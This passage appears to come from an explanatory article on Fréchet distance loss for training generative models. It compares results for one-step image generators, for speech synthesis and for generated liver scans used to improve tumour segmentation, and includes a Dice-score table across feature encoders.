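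Zhang and colleagues also compared methods for converting the four-step text-to-image model FLUX.2 [klein] 4B into a one-step generator. They scored the images with PickScore, a network trained on people's choices between images. The original model scored 21.85, the FD-loss version 21.62 and the best MGFlow version 21.98. The FD-loss version was faster than the original but, by this estimate, slightly less appealing. The differences are small, and PickScore only predicts people's preferences.

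*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) likewise treats FD-loss as one of several ways to match feature distributions, and trains its Priming models this way. That may explain why Priming-L had a better FD-DINOv2 but lower precision than DiT-XL/2 in Vashist and colleagues' comparison.

### The choice of reference images

A generator trained to lower the score can also acquire the look of the reference images through the mean and covariance of their features in each encoder, without training directly on the images. Yang and colleagues trained two one-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one on the statistics of 3 million web photographs and the other on those of 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o. In their samples, the first tends towards photographs and the second towards illustrations.

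### Medical images and speech

In *Fréchet Distance Loss on Speech Representations for Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a Fréchet distance in a fixed speech encoder to the usual training objectives. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the generated medical scans were useful, which is stronger evidence than another Fréchet distance would be.

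Their generator produces a scan to fit a given outline of an organ and its tumours. They used its images as extra training data for a second network that marks tumours, then tested that network on real scans from other patients. The table gives the Dice score for tumours in two sets of liver scans. This score measures the overlap between the marked and true tumour areas, with 100% being a perfect match. RadInceptionV3, BiomedCLIP and MedDINOv3 were trained on medical images.

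| Extra training data | LiTS | MCT-LTDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans, rotated, stretched or otherwise altered | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| Generated scans, no FD-loss | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| FD-loss with Inception | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| FD-loss with RadInceptionV3 | 47.2% | 52.4% |
| FD-loss with BiomedCLIP | 47.7% | 62.9% |
| FD-loss with MedDINOv3 | 52.3% | 64.5% |

Training the generator with FD-loss on Inception features made its images less useful than training without FD-loss, while using MedDINOv3 features made them more useful. RadInceptionV3, which was also trained on medical data, gave the worst result on MCT-LTDiag, so medical training data alone did not guarantee a gain.

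Marshall and colleagues chose the best encoder using the same results they report, which probably exaggerates the benefit. On brain scans, the best encoder raised the Dice score by only one to two percentage points, and altered real scans did slightly better.

With MedDINOv3 features and the LiTS scans, training the generator on only one part of the Fréchet formula gave worse results than using no FD-loss at all. Matching only the means gave a Dice score of 27.3%, and matching only the covariances gave 41.7%, compared with 52.3% for the full formula.
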